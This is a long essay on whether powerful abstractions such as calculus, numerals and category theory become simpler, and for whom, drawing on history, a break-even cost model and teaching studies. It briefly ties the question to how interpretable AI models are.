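# Do powerful abstractions become simpler for people? The record of calculus, category theory and quantum theory, and what it implies for concepts found by AI

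## What would it mean for an abstraction to become simpler?

An abstraction is a concept that keeps what many cases share and drops the rest, so that one piece of reasoning covers them all. The number seven applies to sheep, days and coins, and a sum that is right for sheep is also right for coins. A formalism is a system of notation and rules for writing down a theory and calculating with it. Mathematics and physics have grown largely by acquiring new formalisms, including calculus in the seventeenth century, the several formalisms of quantum theory from the 1920s, and category theory (a general language for mathematical structures and the maps between them) from the 1940s.

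Scientists have often said that powerful abstractions make their subject simpler, but students who meet calculus or quantum theory for the first time tend not to agree. The two groups differ partly because "simpler" can mean at least four different things, and partly because the same idea can be simple for an expert and hard for a beginner.

### Hilbert, Mach and Whitehead

David Hilbert (1900) ended *Mathematical Problems*, the Paris lecture in which he set out open problems for the new century, by addressing the worry that mathematics was growing so fast it might split into branches whose specialists could scarcely understand one another. He answered that "every real advance" comes with "sharper tools and simpler methods", which help people understand earlier theories and let them discard older, more complicated developments. He thought an investigator who mastered these tools could then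 find his way around the whole subject.

In Hilbert's account, the "individual investigator", a research mathematician, gains only once he has made the tools his own. Hilbert did not say how long that takes, but he did say that new concepts "necessarily" bring new signs, which somebody has to learn. Elsewhere in the lecture he quoted an old French mathematician's rule that a theory is incomplete until you can explain it to the first man you meet on the street. His own examples of simplification, though, come from specialized mathematics. He thought the most striking was the calculus of variations, which looks for the curve or surface that makes some quantity smallest or largest. Karl Weierstrass had put it on a rigorous footing, and his approach spared mathematicians who worked on such problems the laborious calculation of the "second variation".

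Eighteen years earlier the physicist Ernst Mach had offered a reason why science should move this way in *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*, an address to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Vienna. The mind has limited powers and can never take in the whole world, so it has to economise. Galileo's law replaces a full table of falling bodies, because anyone who has the formula can rebuild any line of the table. Logarithm tables work similarly, because somebody did the calculation once and everyone afterwards reuses it. Mach even said that direct counting could solve every problem in mathematics, given enough time, and that methods reduce a lifetime of counting to a few minutes. This is too strong, since no amount of counting proves a theorem about all numbers, but it shows that the saving he had in mind was in operations. He also acknowledged that a law always contains less than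 the facts, since it keeps only the aspect that matters to us, and that an old law can become an obstacle when new experience comes in.

Mach knew that people do not always understand the ideas they use. Students of mathematics, he remarked, have an uncomfortable feeling that their pencil is more intelligent than they are, and Euler confessed to it too. Mach's remedy was to remember that other people had these ideas first and that "we can think over again at will any one of those alien thoughts", though he gave no argument for this. Whether he was right matters to interpretability researchers, who study what AI models compute internally and which concepts they use, because a model may reach its answers through concepts that no person had first. If powerful concepts necessarily become clear to people, stronger models should become easier to interpret, and if not, they may become harder. Chris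 Olah, a pioneer of the field, drew his guess as a graph of interpretability against model strength.

Alfred North Whitehead made the case for notation. In *An introduction to mathematics* (1911), a short book for the general public, he wrote that a good notation works "by relieving the brain of all unnecessary work", which leaves it free for harder problems. His example was the ordinary numerals that Europe took from India by way of the Arabic world. Nothing, he thought, would astonish an ancient Greek mathematician more than to learn that the whole population of Western Europe, thanks to compulsory education, could divide the largest numbers. (Another printing of the book has only "a large proportion" of the population.)

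The mathematician Thomas Hales (2024), in *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"*, highlights two more passages. In one, Whitehead discusses the story that Alexander the Great asked his geometry tutor for shorter proofs and was told that geometry has no royal road. Whitehead thought the tutor was wrong, because proofs get shorter as a science grows richer in ideas. In the other, he measures the advance of civilization by how many important operations people can perform "without thinking about them". This second claim is about effort rather than understanding, since a person can perform an operation without thinking and have no idea why it works.

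Hales also describes a case that is hard to reconcile with these remarks, in which a first-rate specialist cited a simplifying idea without seeing its significance. The logician Charles Peirce had a notation for "for all" and "there exists" by 1883. Whitehead cited the research of Peirce and his students in his 1898 treatise on algebra. In Hales's reading, he missed the significance of the notation until after his collaborator Bertrand Russell met the Italian logician Giuseppe Peano in 1900. Whitehead later called "any" and "some" fundamental to the nature of mathematics.

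### Four things "simpler" can mean

Whitehead's example of numerals helps distinguish the meanings of "simpler". In positional notation, a digit's value depends on its place, so the 5 in 51 means fifty and the 5 in 512 means five hundred. Ten signs are therefore enough to write any whole number.

An abstraction can become simpler by becoming *shorter to state*. The number 3,888 takes four digits in our notation but fifteen letters in Roman numerals (MMMDCCCLXXXVIII), though some numbers, such as 1,000 (M), are shorter in Roman numerals. Symbols can also shorten rules. Whitehead invited anyone who doubted this to write out x + y = y + x in words.

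*Easier to use* means that each problem takes less effort once a person knows the method, which mattered to merchants. The historian Raffaele Danna's *Figuring Out* (2021) traces the numerals through 1,280 practical arithmetic texts from 1202 to 1600. In a typical example he gives, from Florence in about 1339, a mark of silver (8 ounces) costs 75 soldi in Avignon and weighs 8¼ ounces by the weights of Genoa. To find the price per mark at which he would break even in Genoa, a trader multiplies 8 by 75 and divides the resulting 600 by 8¼, which gives 72 soldi and 8 8/11 denari.

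How much effort this saved depends on the alternative. According to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, nobody did arithmetic with Roman numerals. People moved counters on a board, where addition is quite easy and the other operations work much like modern written ones, and recorded the result in numerals. Roman numerals may also deserve a better reputation. In *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, Schlimm and Neth (2008) modelled each step of addition and multiplication in both systems and found them computationally similar, with intricate trade-offs, though they acknowledge that many people dispute this. Danna lists narrower advantages than Whitehead does, and they are easier to believe: a merchant using the new numerals needs no separate counting device, can check a calculation without repeating all of it, and has a standard notation for fractions.

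Whether a method is *easier to learn* is a separate question, and the numerals were hard to learn at first. Pupils had to be able to read and write before they could learn written arithmetic. Italian commercial cities developed special schools for it, usually for children between 11 and 13, and Danna reports more than 70 documented masters in Florence alone. Asian Review of Books' *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals* notes that base ten was also a poor fit for medieval weights and measures, which did not come neatly in tens. The answer about the silver ends in denari, and because a soldo had twelve of them, the pupil had to do one more conversion after the division.

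Finally, a method can be *easier to understand*, meaning that a person sees why it works and can tell when it will fail. The Italian manuals barely attempted this. They generally gave a rule without a demonstration, followed by solved examples, most of which applied the "rule of three", which finds the missing term of a proportion when the other three are known. A boy could leave school able to price silver in Genoa without being able to say why the rule gave the right price. *Learning and understanding numeral systems* (Lengnink and Schlimm, 2010) treats how numerals convey the meaning of numbers as a separate question from how well they serve for calculation. The old system has some advantage in conveying meaning, because a child who forgets what III means can count the strokes, but can't work out the meaning of 3 that way.

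### Specialists, practitioners and beginners

Who benefits matters as much as what the benefit is. Specialists develop an abstraction or centre their work on it. Ordinary practitioners use it for other work, as an engineer uses calculus. Beginners have not learned it yet, and many will never use it much. In fourteenth-century Florence, the masters who competed to solve ever harder problems were specialists, the merchant-bankers who consulted them were practitioners, and the eleven-year-olds were beginners.

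An abstraction can pass from one group to another. Hales observes that mathematics and engineering students in 1910 knew vectors far less well than students do today, and Whitehead's book helped to popularize them. Practitioners can also adopt a new tool without giving up the old ones. Danna's merchants went on using Roman numerals and the reckoning table alongside the new figures, and he thinks they probably switched between them as convenient, as one would expect if each tool took less effort for some jobs.

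### When does a new method pay for itself?

None of these writers did the following sum, but it keeps the different costs apart. Call the time and prior knowledge that a person needs before using a method at all its entry cost, and the effort of solving one problem afterwards its cost per use. An old method has entry cost L1 and cost per use c1, and a new one has L2 and c2. After n problems the old method has cost L1 + n × c1 in total, and the new one L2 + n × c2. If the new method is harder to learn and quicker to use, the totals meet when

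n = (L2 − L1) / (c1 − c2).

In an invented example, the old method takes 20 hours to learn and 5 hours per problem, and the new one takes 200 hours to learn and 1 hour per problem. The time saved by the new method equals the extra time spent learning it after (200 − 20) / (5 − 1) = 45 problems.

| Problems solved | Old method, total hours | New method, total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 210 |
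| 45 | 245 | 245 |
| 100 | 520 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 5,020 | 1,200 |

A specialist who solves a thousand problems with the new method saves 3,820 hours and will sincerely report that it made everything simpler. Someone who needs the same method only ten times in a lifetime loses 140 hours and is equally right to call it a complication.

The break-even point depends on what a person already knows and how well the new method is taught. Someone who knows the old method has already spent the 20 hours needed to learn it, so the new method has to save them the full 200 hours it takes to learn, which requires 50 problems. If a good textbook cuts those 200 hours to 100, a beginner breaks even after 20 problems. Many occasional users who were right not to learn the new method would then be right to learn it, although the abstraction itself has not changed.

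Something similar seems to have happened with the numerals, except that here n changed. Leonardo of Pisa (Fibonacci) explained them at length in Latin in 1202, but the schools and manuals that taught them to merchants date from the end of that century. In between, Tuscan merchants had stopped travelling with their goods and begun to work through agents abroad, and they were developing the bill of exchange, which turned payments and loans into currency conversions. Danna argues that the growing need for multiplication, division and fractions made the gains from the new system outweigh the effort of adopting it. Nobody recorded the hours involved, so this is only a plausible reading, but it fits the dates well.

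The sum has no term for understanding. It also assumes that the old method can do the job, and where it can't, the new one may be worth having for a single problem. Nor does the sum account for who bears the effort of learning. Whitehead's Europeans could divide large numbers because the law had required them to go to school as children, not because they had weighed L2 against the benefits.

### What would count as evidence for "necessarily"?

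Few people would dispute that advances often make work easier for specialists. Hilbert's claim that every advance does this is much stronger, and the idea that a powerful abstraction must in time become simple for everyone who uses it is stronger still. A list of successes cannot establish this last claim, particularly because successes are the easiest cases to find. The abstractions that somebody managed to simplify are in school textbooks, while the ones that stayed hard are in specialist journals or forgotten.

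Better evidence would be that beginners need less effort to get started, or that practitioners adopt a new method voluntarily. A general reason why simplification has to happen would be better still. Mach's point that the mind is limited is a candidate, but it explains only why people look for economical concepts, not why they should always find them.

One clear counterexample would be enough to refute the claim. It would be an abstraction that solved problems earlier methods could not, that capable people had tried hard to teach, and that still took its ordinary users more effort than the best alternative. The comparison has to be with the best alternative because a weak one makes any abstraction look easy. For example, a rival to Roman numerals should be compared with the counting board, not with Roman numerals on paper.

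Defenders of the claim can answer such a case in two ways. They can deny that the abstraction was a "real" advance, in Hilbert's word. If their only ground is that it stayed hard, they have made the claim true by definition, so they need another test of a real advance, such as the problems it solved. Or they can say that the abstraction will still become simpler, a reply that deserves more consideration. Danna finds that the numerals still had only a limited circulation in England at the end of the sixteenth century, almost four hundred years after Fibonacci's book, and an Englishman who had dismissed them in 1550 would have been wrong. But England had few manuals of practical arithmetic before the second half of that century. The reply is less convincing for an abstraction that is still hard after generations of organised teaching than for one that hardly anybody has tried to teach.

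## For whom did calculus make mathematics easier?

Calculus is the mathematics of change and accumulation. Differentiation finds how fast one quantity changes as another does, which on a graph is the steepness of a curve. Integration adds up infinitely many small pieces to find areas, lengths and volumes. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz independently found general rules for both in the 1660s and 1670s. Earlier mathematicians had solved some of the same problems without those rules, so working one problem both ways can show how much work the rules save.

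### The area under a parabola, done twice

How large is the area between the curve y = x² and the horizontal axis from x = 0 to x = 1?

Archimedes had a way of answering such questions in the third century BC, now known as exhaustion because it uses up an area with shapes of known size. In modern coordinates it goes like this. Draw the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The area under the line is 1/2, so the task is to find the sliver between the line and the curve and subtract it. Fit a triangle into the sliver, with its third corner on the curve at x = 1/2. Its area is 1/8. That leaves two thinner slivers, and a triangle fits into each of them in the same way. A triangle that spans a sliver of width w has area w³/8, so halving the width makes each triangle one eighth as large. There are twice as many of them, so every round adds a quarter of what the round before it added:

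1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + …

Archimedes avoided adding up infinitely many terms by showing that the total after any number of rounds falls short of a fixed number, here 1/6, by exactly one third of the last term. If the sliver were larger than 1/6, the triangles would eventually total more than 1/6, because each round fills more than half of the space that is left. But their total is always less than 1/6. If the sliver were smaller than 1/6, the triangles would eventually come so close to 1/6 that they covered more than the sliver containing them, which is impossible. The sliver is therefore exactly 1/6, and the area under the curve is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3.

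To find the area under y = x² from x = 0 to x = 1 with calculus, you raise the power of x by one and divide by the new power. That turns x² into x³/3, which is 1/3 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0, so the area is 1/3.

This comparison slightly favors calculus, because Archimedes proved his result and the calculus student only applies a rule that somebody else proved. Anyone who knew Archimedes' theorem about parabolas could quote it in a line too. The real difference is that the calculus rule also works for other curves. For y = x⁴ it gives 1/5 just as quickly, but a geometer has to find a new argument, because the second round of triangles adds 31/112 of the first instead of a quarter. Guillaume de l'Hôpital, the French nobleman who wrote the first textbook of differential calculus, made much the same point in its preface, which MacTutor's *L'Hôpital* gives in English. He admired the ancients but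 found in their work "no more than a succession of special cases".

### What Leibniz promised, and to whom

Leibniz published his differential calculus in 1684, in a short paper that gave rules for sums, products, quotients, powers and roots. With these rules, a user could find a tangent without first clearing the equation of fractions and roots, a step that earlier methods required and that could take pages. The rules also worked for curves such as the cycloid, which no algebraic equation describes.

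Leibniz's showpiece was a problem about light. A ray travelling from a point in air to a point in water takes the path for which the length in each medium, multiplied by that medium's resistance, adds up to the smallest total. Leibniz wrote the two lengths as square roots, applied his rule for roots, set the change in the total to zero (as it must be at a minimum) and had the law of refraction in a few lines. Learned men had looked for such results in roundabout ways, he wrote, but someone "versed in this calculus" could now get them "as by magic" (as translated in Dirk Struik's anthology *A Source Book in Mathematics, 1200-1800*). Two years later he added that such theorems followed so easily that nobody would need to teach or memorise them any more.

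Very few people knew the new calculus well, though. Edward Worth Library's *L'Hôpital* quotes the historian Henk Bos, who thought Leibniz's publications did not make it easy to learn and his followers' first articles were no better. Struik's notes describe Leibniz as often quite obscure just when he had something exciting to report. The followers were chiefly two brothers from Basel, Jakob and Johann Bernoulli, who took up the subject soon after Leibniz's 1684 paper. The brothers and Leibniz had worked out almost all of today's elementary calculus by 1700. L'Hôpital was already a good mathematician, but he still paid Johann Bernoulli to tutor him.

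His textbook of 1696, *Analyse des infiniment petits*, set out definitions, two postulates and a few rules, followed by many applications. Cynthia Huffman, a mathematician at Pittsburg State University, notes that new editions appeared until 1781 and that the book is credited with bringing many French mathematicians to Leibniz's calculus. So calculus first helped a handful of specialists, who could solve problems with less work. Twelve years later, the textbook made it easier for a wider group to learn.

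### Berkeley's objection

The rules relied on an odd step, which was to drop infinitely small quantities. To find how fast x² grows, you increase x by an infinitely small amount dx. Then x² increases by (x + dx)² − x², which is 2x·dx + dx². Dividing by dx gives 2x + dx, and dropping the leftover dx because it is infinitely small gives 2x. L'Hôpital's first postulate explicitly lets you treat two quantities as the same if they differ only by an infinitely small one. He thought no serious reader could reject it.

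In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley rejected calculus's reasoning about infinitely small quantities. He addressed the book to an "infidel mathematician" and asked whether people who believed in such quantities had any business mocking the mysteries of religion. His logical point does not depend on his motive. Dividing by an increment assumes that it is not zero, so a proof that later drops the increment as zero contradicts that assumption and must give up whatever followed from it. Berkeley also rejected Newton's version, which used "evanescent" increments on the point of vanishing, and suggested calling them "the Ghosts of departed Quantities".

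Berkeley accepted that calculus gave correct answers. Using the tangent to a parabola as an example, he argued that mathematicians made two equal and opposite errors, which cancelled. He also accepted that people could solve problems with the rules without thinking about the foundations, and compared them to a sailor who navigates by rules taken from an astronomy he doesn't understand. The comparison fits most people who have used calculus since. In 1734 it arguably fit the experts too, because the method had become far easier to use before anybody could satisfactorily explain why it worked.

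### The limit, stated in full

In the nineteenth century Augustin-Louis Cauchy and then Karl Weierstrass rebuilt calculus without infinitely small quantities. They used limits, and the definition that came out of their work, with its Greek letters epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), is the one that mathematics students still learn:

*The limit of f(x) as x approaches c is L if, for every number ε > 0, there is a number δ > 0 such that, for every x with 0 < |x − c| < δ, we have |f(x) − L| < ε.*

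A function has the limit L at c if, however small a tolerance ε a sceptic chooses, you can name a distance δ such that every x within δ of c, other than c itself, gives a value within ε of L. For x², the average rate of growth over a nonzero increment h is 2x + h. This differs from 2x by |h|, so δ = ε always works and the limit as h approaches zero is 2x. Because h is never zero, Berkeley's contradiction does not arise.

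The epsilon-delta definition made the limit a much harder concept. *Back to Classics* (2011) calls the definition "shockingly complicated" and blames its three quantifiers (for every ε, there is a δ, for every x), whose order matters. If you swap the first two, one δ must work for every ε, which is possible only if the function is constant near c. Saying that a function has a limit, without saying which, takes a fourth quantifier. *Back to Classics* argues for a rival approach, so its judgment of the standard one may be biased, but readers can count the quantifiers themselves.

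Precise definitions helped specialists a lot. In 1821 Cauchy had stated that if infinitely many continuous functions have a sum, that sum is also continuous, and in 1826 Niels Henrik Abel produced a counterexample. Precise definitions let mathematicians work out which extra condition the theorem needed, and so tell when a familiar operation would fail. People who worked only with ordinary functions hardly ever met such failures. They went on differentiating x² to get 2x and finding that the area under the parabola from 0 to 1 is 1/3, as l'Hôpital would have done.

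Weierstrass's rigour only partly fits Hilbert's remark that every real advance brings simpler methods, though Hilbert named it as an example. He was probably right for people working on the calculus of variations. But for someone meeting limits for the first time, the epsilon-delta definition is longer than "infinitely close" and harder to learn and apply. Few would deny that it was a real advance, but ordinary users avoided its difficulty because they could ignore it.

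### Dots, d's and the British

Newton wrote ẋ for the rate at which a quantity x changes. Leibniz wrote dx for a small difference in x, and his rate of change is a ratio of two of them, dy/dx. On simple problems it makes no difference which you use. One of Newton's own examples starts from the equation x³ − ax² + axy − y³ = 0 and arrives at

3x²ẋ − 2axẋ + aẋy + aẏx − 3y²ẏ = 0.

Put dx for ẋ and dy for ẏ and you have Leibniz's answer.

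Leibniz's notation helps more when one quantity depends on another through a third. If y depends on u and u depends on x, then dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx. The rule is hard to get wrong because it looks like cancelling fractions. Newton's dot does not show which variable the change is measured against, so the user has to remember it. The dx in an integral helps in a similar way when you change variables. L'Hôpital noticed the advantage early, though he belonged to Leibniz's camp. Edmund Stone's 1730 English version of his book replaced Leibniz's notation throughout with Newton's dots, but it still describes Leibniz's method as "much more easy and expeditious, on account of the notation he uses", as quoted by the National Curve Bank.

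*The First Publication on the Differential Calculus*, from History of Information, repeats the traditional account that Leibniz had the better notation and that a breach between British and Continental mathematicians lasted until the early nineteenth century. Niccolò Guicciardini, a historian of Newtonian mathematics, quotes Morris Kline's 1972 verdict as typical. Kline called the British contributions "trivial" beside the Continental ones, but he attributed this to reverence for Newton's geometry and bad feeling from the priority dispute with Leibniz, not to Newton's dot notation. Guicciardini thinks this view is not altogether wrong but needs revising, because most of the work of some of Newton's disciples was far from purely geometrical.

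Notation was probably a minor reason that British mathematics fell behind the Continent's. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, one of the best Continental mathematicians, replaced differentials with f′(x) in 1797, with no obvious harm to French mathematics. The main problem was that the British had not mastered the theory that Leonhard Euler and others had built since the 1730s, especially for functions of several variables. But the two causes are hard to separate, because readers who had learned Newton's dot notation had to learn another notation to read Euler.

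Cambridge switched to Continental calculus quickly once it decided to. In 1812, undergraduates including Charles Babbage, John Herschel and George Peacock founded the Analytical Society to promote Continental methods, which used d notation instead of the university's dot notation. In 1816 the three published a translation of a French textbook by Sylvestre Lacroix. The next year Peacock, as an examiner for the university's competitive mathematics examination, set questions in the d notation.

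Andrew Warwick's history of Cambridge mathematics, *Masters of Theory* (2003), puts much more weight on what happened afterwards. Ambitious students paid private coaches, who taught them in small groups, drilled them on timed problems and circulated model solutions. William Hopkins coached George Stokes, William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and James Clerk Maxwell, and Edward Routh later coached more than twenty students who came top in their year. On Warwick's account, the new analysis became second nature to Cambridge men because examiners rewarded it and coaches could make a living by teaching it. So a new group of people came to use calculus quickly and reliably, but they were among the ablest students in the country, and most of them needed about three years of almost daily practice.

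### Calculus for engineers

By 1900 engineers needed calculus too, and they had no private coaches. Silvanus Thompson, a physicist who ran a technical college in London, published *Calculus Made Easy* for them in 1910, anonymously at first. The book begins by translating the two symbols that frighten people, d as "a little bit of" and ∫ as "the sum of". To explain why x² grows at the rate 2x, Thompson lets the side of a square grow from x to x + dx. The square gains two thin strips, each of area x·dx, and a corner of area dx². He tells the reader to ignore the corner because it is a little bit of a little bit, so the area grows by 2x·dx.

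L'Hôpital had done the same thing in 1696, and Berkeley had shown what was wrong with it in 1734. Thompson knew that professional mathematicians would object, and did not care. His motto was "What one fool can do, another can", and he accused the writers of advanced textbooks of making easy things hard. If he was right, much of the difficulty his readers had faced in getting started came from teachers who put the foundations first, and someone who only wanted the rules could avoid it. The book is still in print, which is decent evidence that people find it helpful, though nobody measured how much its readers learned.

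### Infinitesimals come back

In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson proved that it is possible to reason with infinitely small numbers without contradiction. His theory, nonstandard analysis, extends the ordinary numbers with infinitesimals, which are smaller than every positive ordinary number but are not zero. In it, a function f is continuous at c if f(x) is infinitely close to f(c) whenever x is infinitely close to c. This definition has no nested quantifiers, but the subject still does, because proving that infinitesimals exist takes a good deal of logic. Beginners accept a few axioms about them instead of learning the proof.

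Old intuitions also became usable again. Scientific American (1972) described how standard analysis finds the area of a circle as the limit of the areas of polygons with more and more sides, while nonstandard analysis can use one polygon with infinitely many sides. L'Hôpital had described curves the same way in his second postulate. Bos, in *Differentials, Higher-Order Differentials and the Derivative in the Leibnizian Calculus* (1974), discussed objections to the view that nonstandard analysis vindicates Leibniz. One difference he listed between nonstandard analysis and Leibniz's calculus was the proof that infinitesimals exist.

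*The Teaching of Elementary Calculus Using the Nonstandard Analysis Approach* (Sullivan, 1976) tested whether calculus is easier to learn with infinitesimals. Five instructors at four small colleges and a high school around Chicago and Milwaukee taught a standard course in 1972–73. The next year they taught the same course from a new textbook by Jerome Keisler, based on infinitesimals. Sullivan gave the 68 students in each year the same fifty-minute test, which the instructors didn't see until both groups had taken it. Where scores were available, the two groups had done similarly on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test.

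They did about equally well at defining basic concepts and computing limits. The differences appeared where students had to explain or justify something.

| Out of 68 students in each group | Standard course | Infinitesimal course |
|---|---|---|
| Did not attempt a simple proof about a limit | 22 | 4 |
| Took limits without justification when computing derivatives | 23 | 1 |
| Described an integral for a volume as a sum | 9 | 16 |
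| Described it as a sum of small volumes | 3 | 10 |
| Said what dx stood for in it | 2 | 16 |

The left-hand column shows how far a student can get by following rules. These were strong students, and of the 58 whose SAT scores Sullivan had, 42 scored 600 or higher out of 800. Most could do the routine work, but only nine of the 68 mentioned that an integral is a sum, which is what the symbol ∫, a stretched S, stands for. Only two gave a satisfactory proof that a function equal to x² everywhere except at x = 2 has the limit 4 there. One instructor said that earlier students had found the dx in an integral very mysterious.

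The comparison has weaknesses. Sullivan did not randomise, the instructors had volunteered to try the new method, and they had an extra year's experience when they taught the second group. But they had far more practice with standard proofs, which should have favoured the standard course. *Teaching Calculus with Infinitesimals* (Hernandez and Lopez Fernandez, 2018) later corroborated Sullivan's results and found similar ones for the elementary integral. Sullivan warned that the new method was not "Calculus made easy", since students with poor algebra would still struggle.

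Hardly any calculus courses adopted the approach. Teachers and textbook authors already knew how to work with limits, and their students would meet limits in the next course anyway. It would have been a long time before the approach saved teachers and authors more effort than it took to learn, even if beginners would have gained from the first week.

### A barrier for 300,000 students a year

Many students now take calculus only because their degree requires it. *Establishing a New Standard of Care for Calculus Students*, a randomised trial by Kramer, Fuller and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, reports that roughly 300,000 students in the United States take a first university course in calculus each year. At Florida International University in Miami, where they ran the trial, an average of 55% of students had passed the course over the preceding six semesters, with pass rates ranging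 from 13% to 88%. A student who fails may have to give up a degree in science or engineering before calculus has made any mathematics easier for them.

The trial tested whether better teaching would help. The researchers randomly assigned 1,019 students to ordinary lecture-based sections or to active sections, which covered the same mathematics but spent most of the class on problems in small groups, with help from other undergraduates. After the usual period for changing courses, 811 students were still in their assigned sections (417 in the active sections and 394 in the lectures). Nineteen instructors taught them over three semesters. About two thirds of the final exam was the same for everyone, and trained markers graded that part without knowing which section a student came from.

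The active sections scored 0.774 standard deviations higher on the common questions (95% confidence interval 0.618 to 0.930). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in an active section did better than about 78% of those in lectures. The pass rate in active sections was 11 percentage points higher. Kramer considers this perhaps the largest randomised study of active learning in calculus, according to EdSurge's *Evidence Is Mounting That Calculus Should Be Changed. Will Instructors Heed It?* (2023).

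The measured effect may be somewhat too large. Students were randomised but instructors were not, and those who taught the active sections had said they were willing to change their methods. They also had a training workshop and weekly meetings, which the lecturers did not. Students knew which kind of class they were in. Kramer and colleagues compared the instructors' backgrounds and past grades and found them similar, so I would not expect these problems to explain all of an effect this large, though they could explain part of it.

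The common questions asked students to evaluate limits and integrals, sketch curves, and find maxima and minima. The results therefore show that students learned to use calculus better, but are weaker evidence of whether they could have explained an integral, as Sullivan's test required. The effect varied by field of study and was larger among biology students (0.925 standard deviations), most of whom will need calculus only as a tool for other work.

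## For whom did category theory make mathematics and programming easier?

People outside mathematics need to calculate areas and rates of change, so calculus had potential users from the start. Category theory began as a language for comparing branches of mathematics, and people don't use it for such calculations. Any work it saves comes from letting mathematicians prove a result once instead of separately in every branch.

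### One definition, three kinds of product

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow goes from A to B and another from B to C, they combine into an arrow from A to C. When three arrows follow one another, combining either neighbouring pair first gives the same result. Every object has an identity arrow to itself, and combining it with another arrow leaves that other arrow unchanged.

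In the category of sets, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions, but arrows can be much simpler. For example, the positive whole numbers form a category with one arrow from a to b whenever a divides b. This works because every number divides itself, and if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. If we instead draw an arrow whenever a is less than or equal to b, we get a different category with the same objects.

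A functor maps one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves identities and combinations. For example, sending every number to itself gives a functor from the divisibility category to the size category, because a number is never larger than a number it divides.

A universal property identifies an object by its arrows to or from all the others, rather than by what it consists of. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) introduces the idea with the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers, which is the greatest number less than or equal to every number in the set. Abramsky (2012), in *Logic and Categories As Tools For Building Theories*, gives the universal property that defines a product. A product of A and B is an object P with an arrow to A and an arrow to B. It must also be the best such object, meaning that for any object C with an arrow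 to A and an arrow to B, there is exactly one arrow from C to P that gives back those two arrows when you continue from P to A and from P to B.

Suppose A is a set of shirt sizes and B a set of colours. Their product is the set of all pairs (size, colour), and its two arrows are the functions that give the size and the colour in each pair. If C is the set of shirts in a shop, one function gives each shirt's size and another gives its colour. Exactly one function from C to the product agrees with both, and it sends each shirt to the pair made up of its size and colour.

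In the divisibility category, the product P of 12 and 18 must have an arrow to each, so it must divide both, which leaves 1, 2, 3 and 6. All four divide 6, so the product is 6, the greatest common divisor. In the size category, P must be no larger than either number, and every other number with that property must be no larger than P, so the product is 12, the minimum. *Category Theory for Programming* (Ahrens and Wullaert, 2022) recommends this kind of exercise, in which students try to understand a new definition by working out what it means for an ordered set.

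One proof about products now covers greatest common divisors, minima and sets of pairs. *Packaging Objects* (2026) gives an example that a child could discover. To find the greatest common divisor of 24, 15 and 54, you can first find that of 24 and 15, which is 3, and then that of 3 and 54, which is also 3. Working in stages is safe because an arrow into a product amounts to one arrow into each part. So an arrow into (A × B) × C amounts to three arrows, into A, B and C, and the same is true of A × (B × C). Objects that receive arrows in the same way are interchangeable, so the grouping makes no difference. In the case of sets, ((a, b), c) and (a, (b, c)) are different things, but they match one to one.

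None of this helps somebody who wants the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, because the universal property provides no way to calculate it. The property doesn't guarantee that a greatest common divisor exists either, so somebody has to prove that separately in each category. *What is Category Theory?* (Marquis, 2006) similarly argues that treating a group or an ordering as a category shows how general the concept of a category is, but not that it leads to any new mathematics. In the break-even sum, n is therefore the number of different settings in which a person needs the same theorem, and most people need greatest common divisors in at most one.

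### What Eilenberg and Mac Lane wanted

William Lawvere, who did much to develop category theory in the 1960s, told CIM, a Portuguese mathematics centre, that it arose from a need to unify and simplify the mathematics of the 1930s. Its immediate prompt was a narrower puzzle from Saunders Mac Lane's algebra lectures at the University of Michigan. The topologist Samuel Eilenberg noticed that one of Mac Lane's calculations gave the same answer as one by Norman Steenrod about a complicated space. According to Marquis, trying to explain the coincidence led Eilenberg and Mac Lane to study when a match between two mathematical constructions is "natural", a word mathematicians used freely without a general definition.

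*General Theory of Natural Equivalences* (Eilenberg and MacLane, 1945) starts with vectors. Let L be a finite-dimensional space of vectors, and let T(L) be the space of all linear functions that turn a vector in L into a number. The two spaces have the same dimension, so you can match them up, but you have to choose coordinates first, and different coordinates give different matches. You can match L with T(T(L)) without choosing coordinates, by matching each vector x with the rule "take any function t in T(L) and evaluate it at x".

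To turn this into a definition, they had to consider all vector spaces at once, along with the linear maps between them. A match is natural if matching and then applying a map gives the same result as applying the map and then matching. To state this, they needed T to act on maps as well as on spaces, which makes T a functor, and functors are defined on categories. Mac Lane often said that they invented categories to define functors, and functors to define natural transformations.

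Eilenberg and Mac Lane claimed that category theory let mathematicians check by straightforward computation whether a match between two constructions was natural. They also claimed that it let mathematicians compare constructions from different branches, which might suggest new results by analogy. Both benefits were for people already working in abstract mathematics. Eilenberg thought category theory would need no further papers.

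### Grothendieck's rising sea

Alexander Grothendieck used categories to work on conjectures that André Weil had published in 1949. Weil's conjectures concerned how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems, and linked the answer to the holes in a geometric shape. This link suggested a proof by cohomology, a family of methods that use algebraic objects to study features of a space, such as its holes. But the spaces in Weil's problem seemed to consist of disconnected points, so the existing methods did not apply.

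Colin McLarty's *The Rising Sea* (2003) describes how Grothendieck approached such problems by looking for a theory general enough to make the original problem an easy special case. Grothendieck compared a theorem to a nut, which you can crack with a hammer and chisel or soak until it opens under the pressure of your hand. He also pictured a sea that slowly rises to cover hard ground.

Grothendieck's first big success of this kind concerned cohomology itself. Mathematicians in Paris had one version for spaces and another for groups, which followed the same pattern but relied on different building blocks. When Henri Cartan and Eilenberg wrote a unified account, published in 1956, they had to leave out the version for spaces, although the subject had grown out of it. Grothendieck took as axioms the few properties of arrows that the proofs used. He proved that every category satisfying the axioms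 contains the building blocks that cohomology needs. It was then easy to check that the version for spaces satisfied them too.

Grothendieck's former student Pierre Deligne described a typical Grothendieck proof as a long series of trivial steps in which "nothing seems to happen", until a difficult theorem appears at the end. McLarty writes, somewhat ironically, that Grothendieck "simplified" a few pages of definitions into 102 pages of category theory, which many people found far too much for the problem. Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné later expanded an 80-page paper by Jean-Pierre Serre into a treatise of about 1,000 pages.

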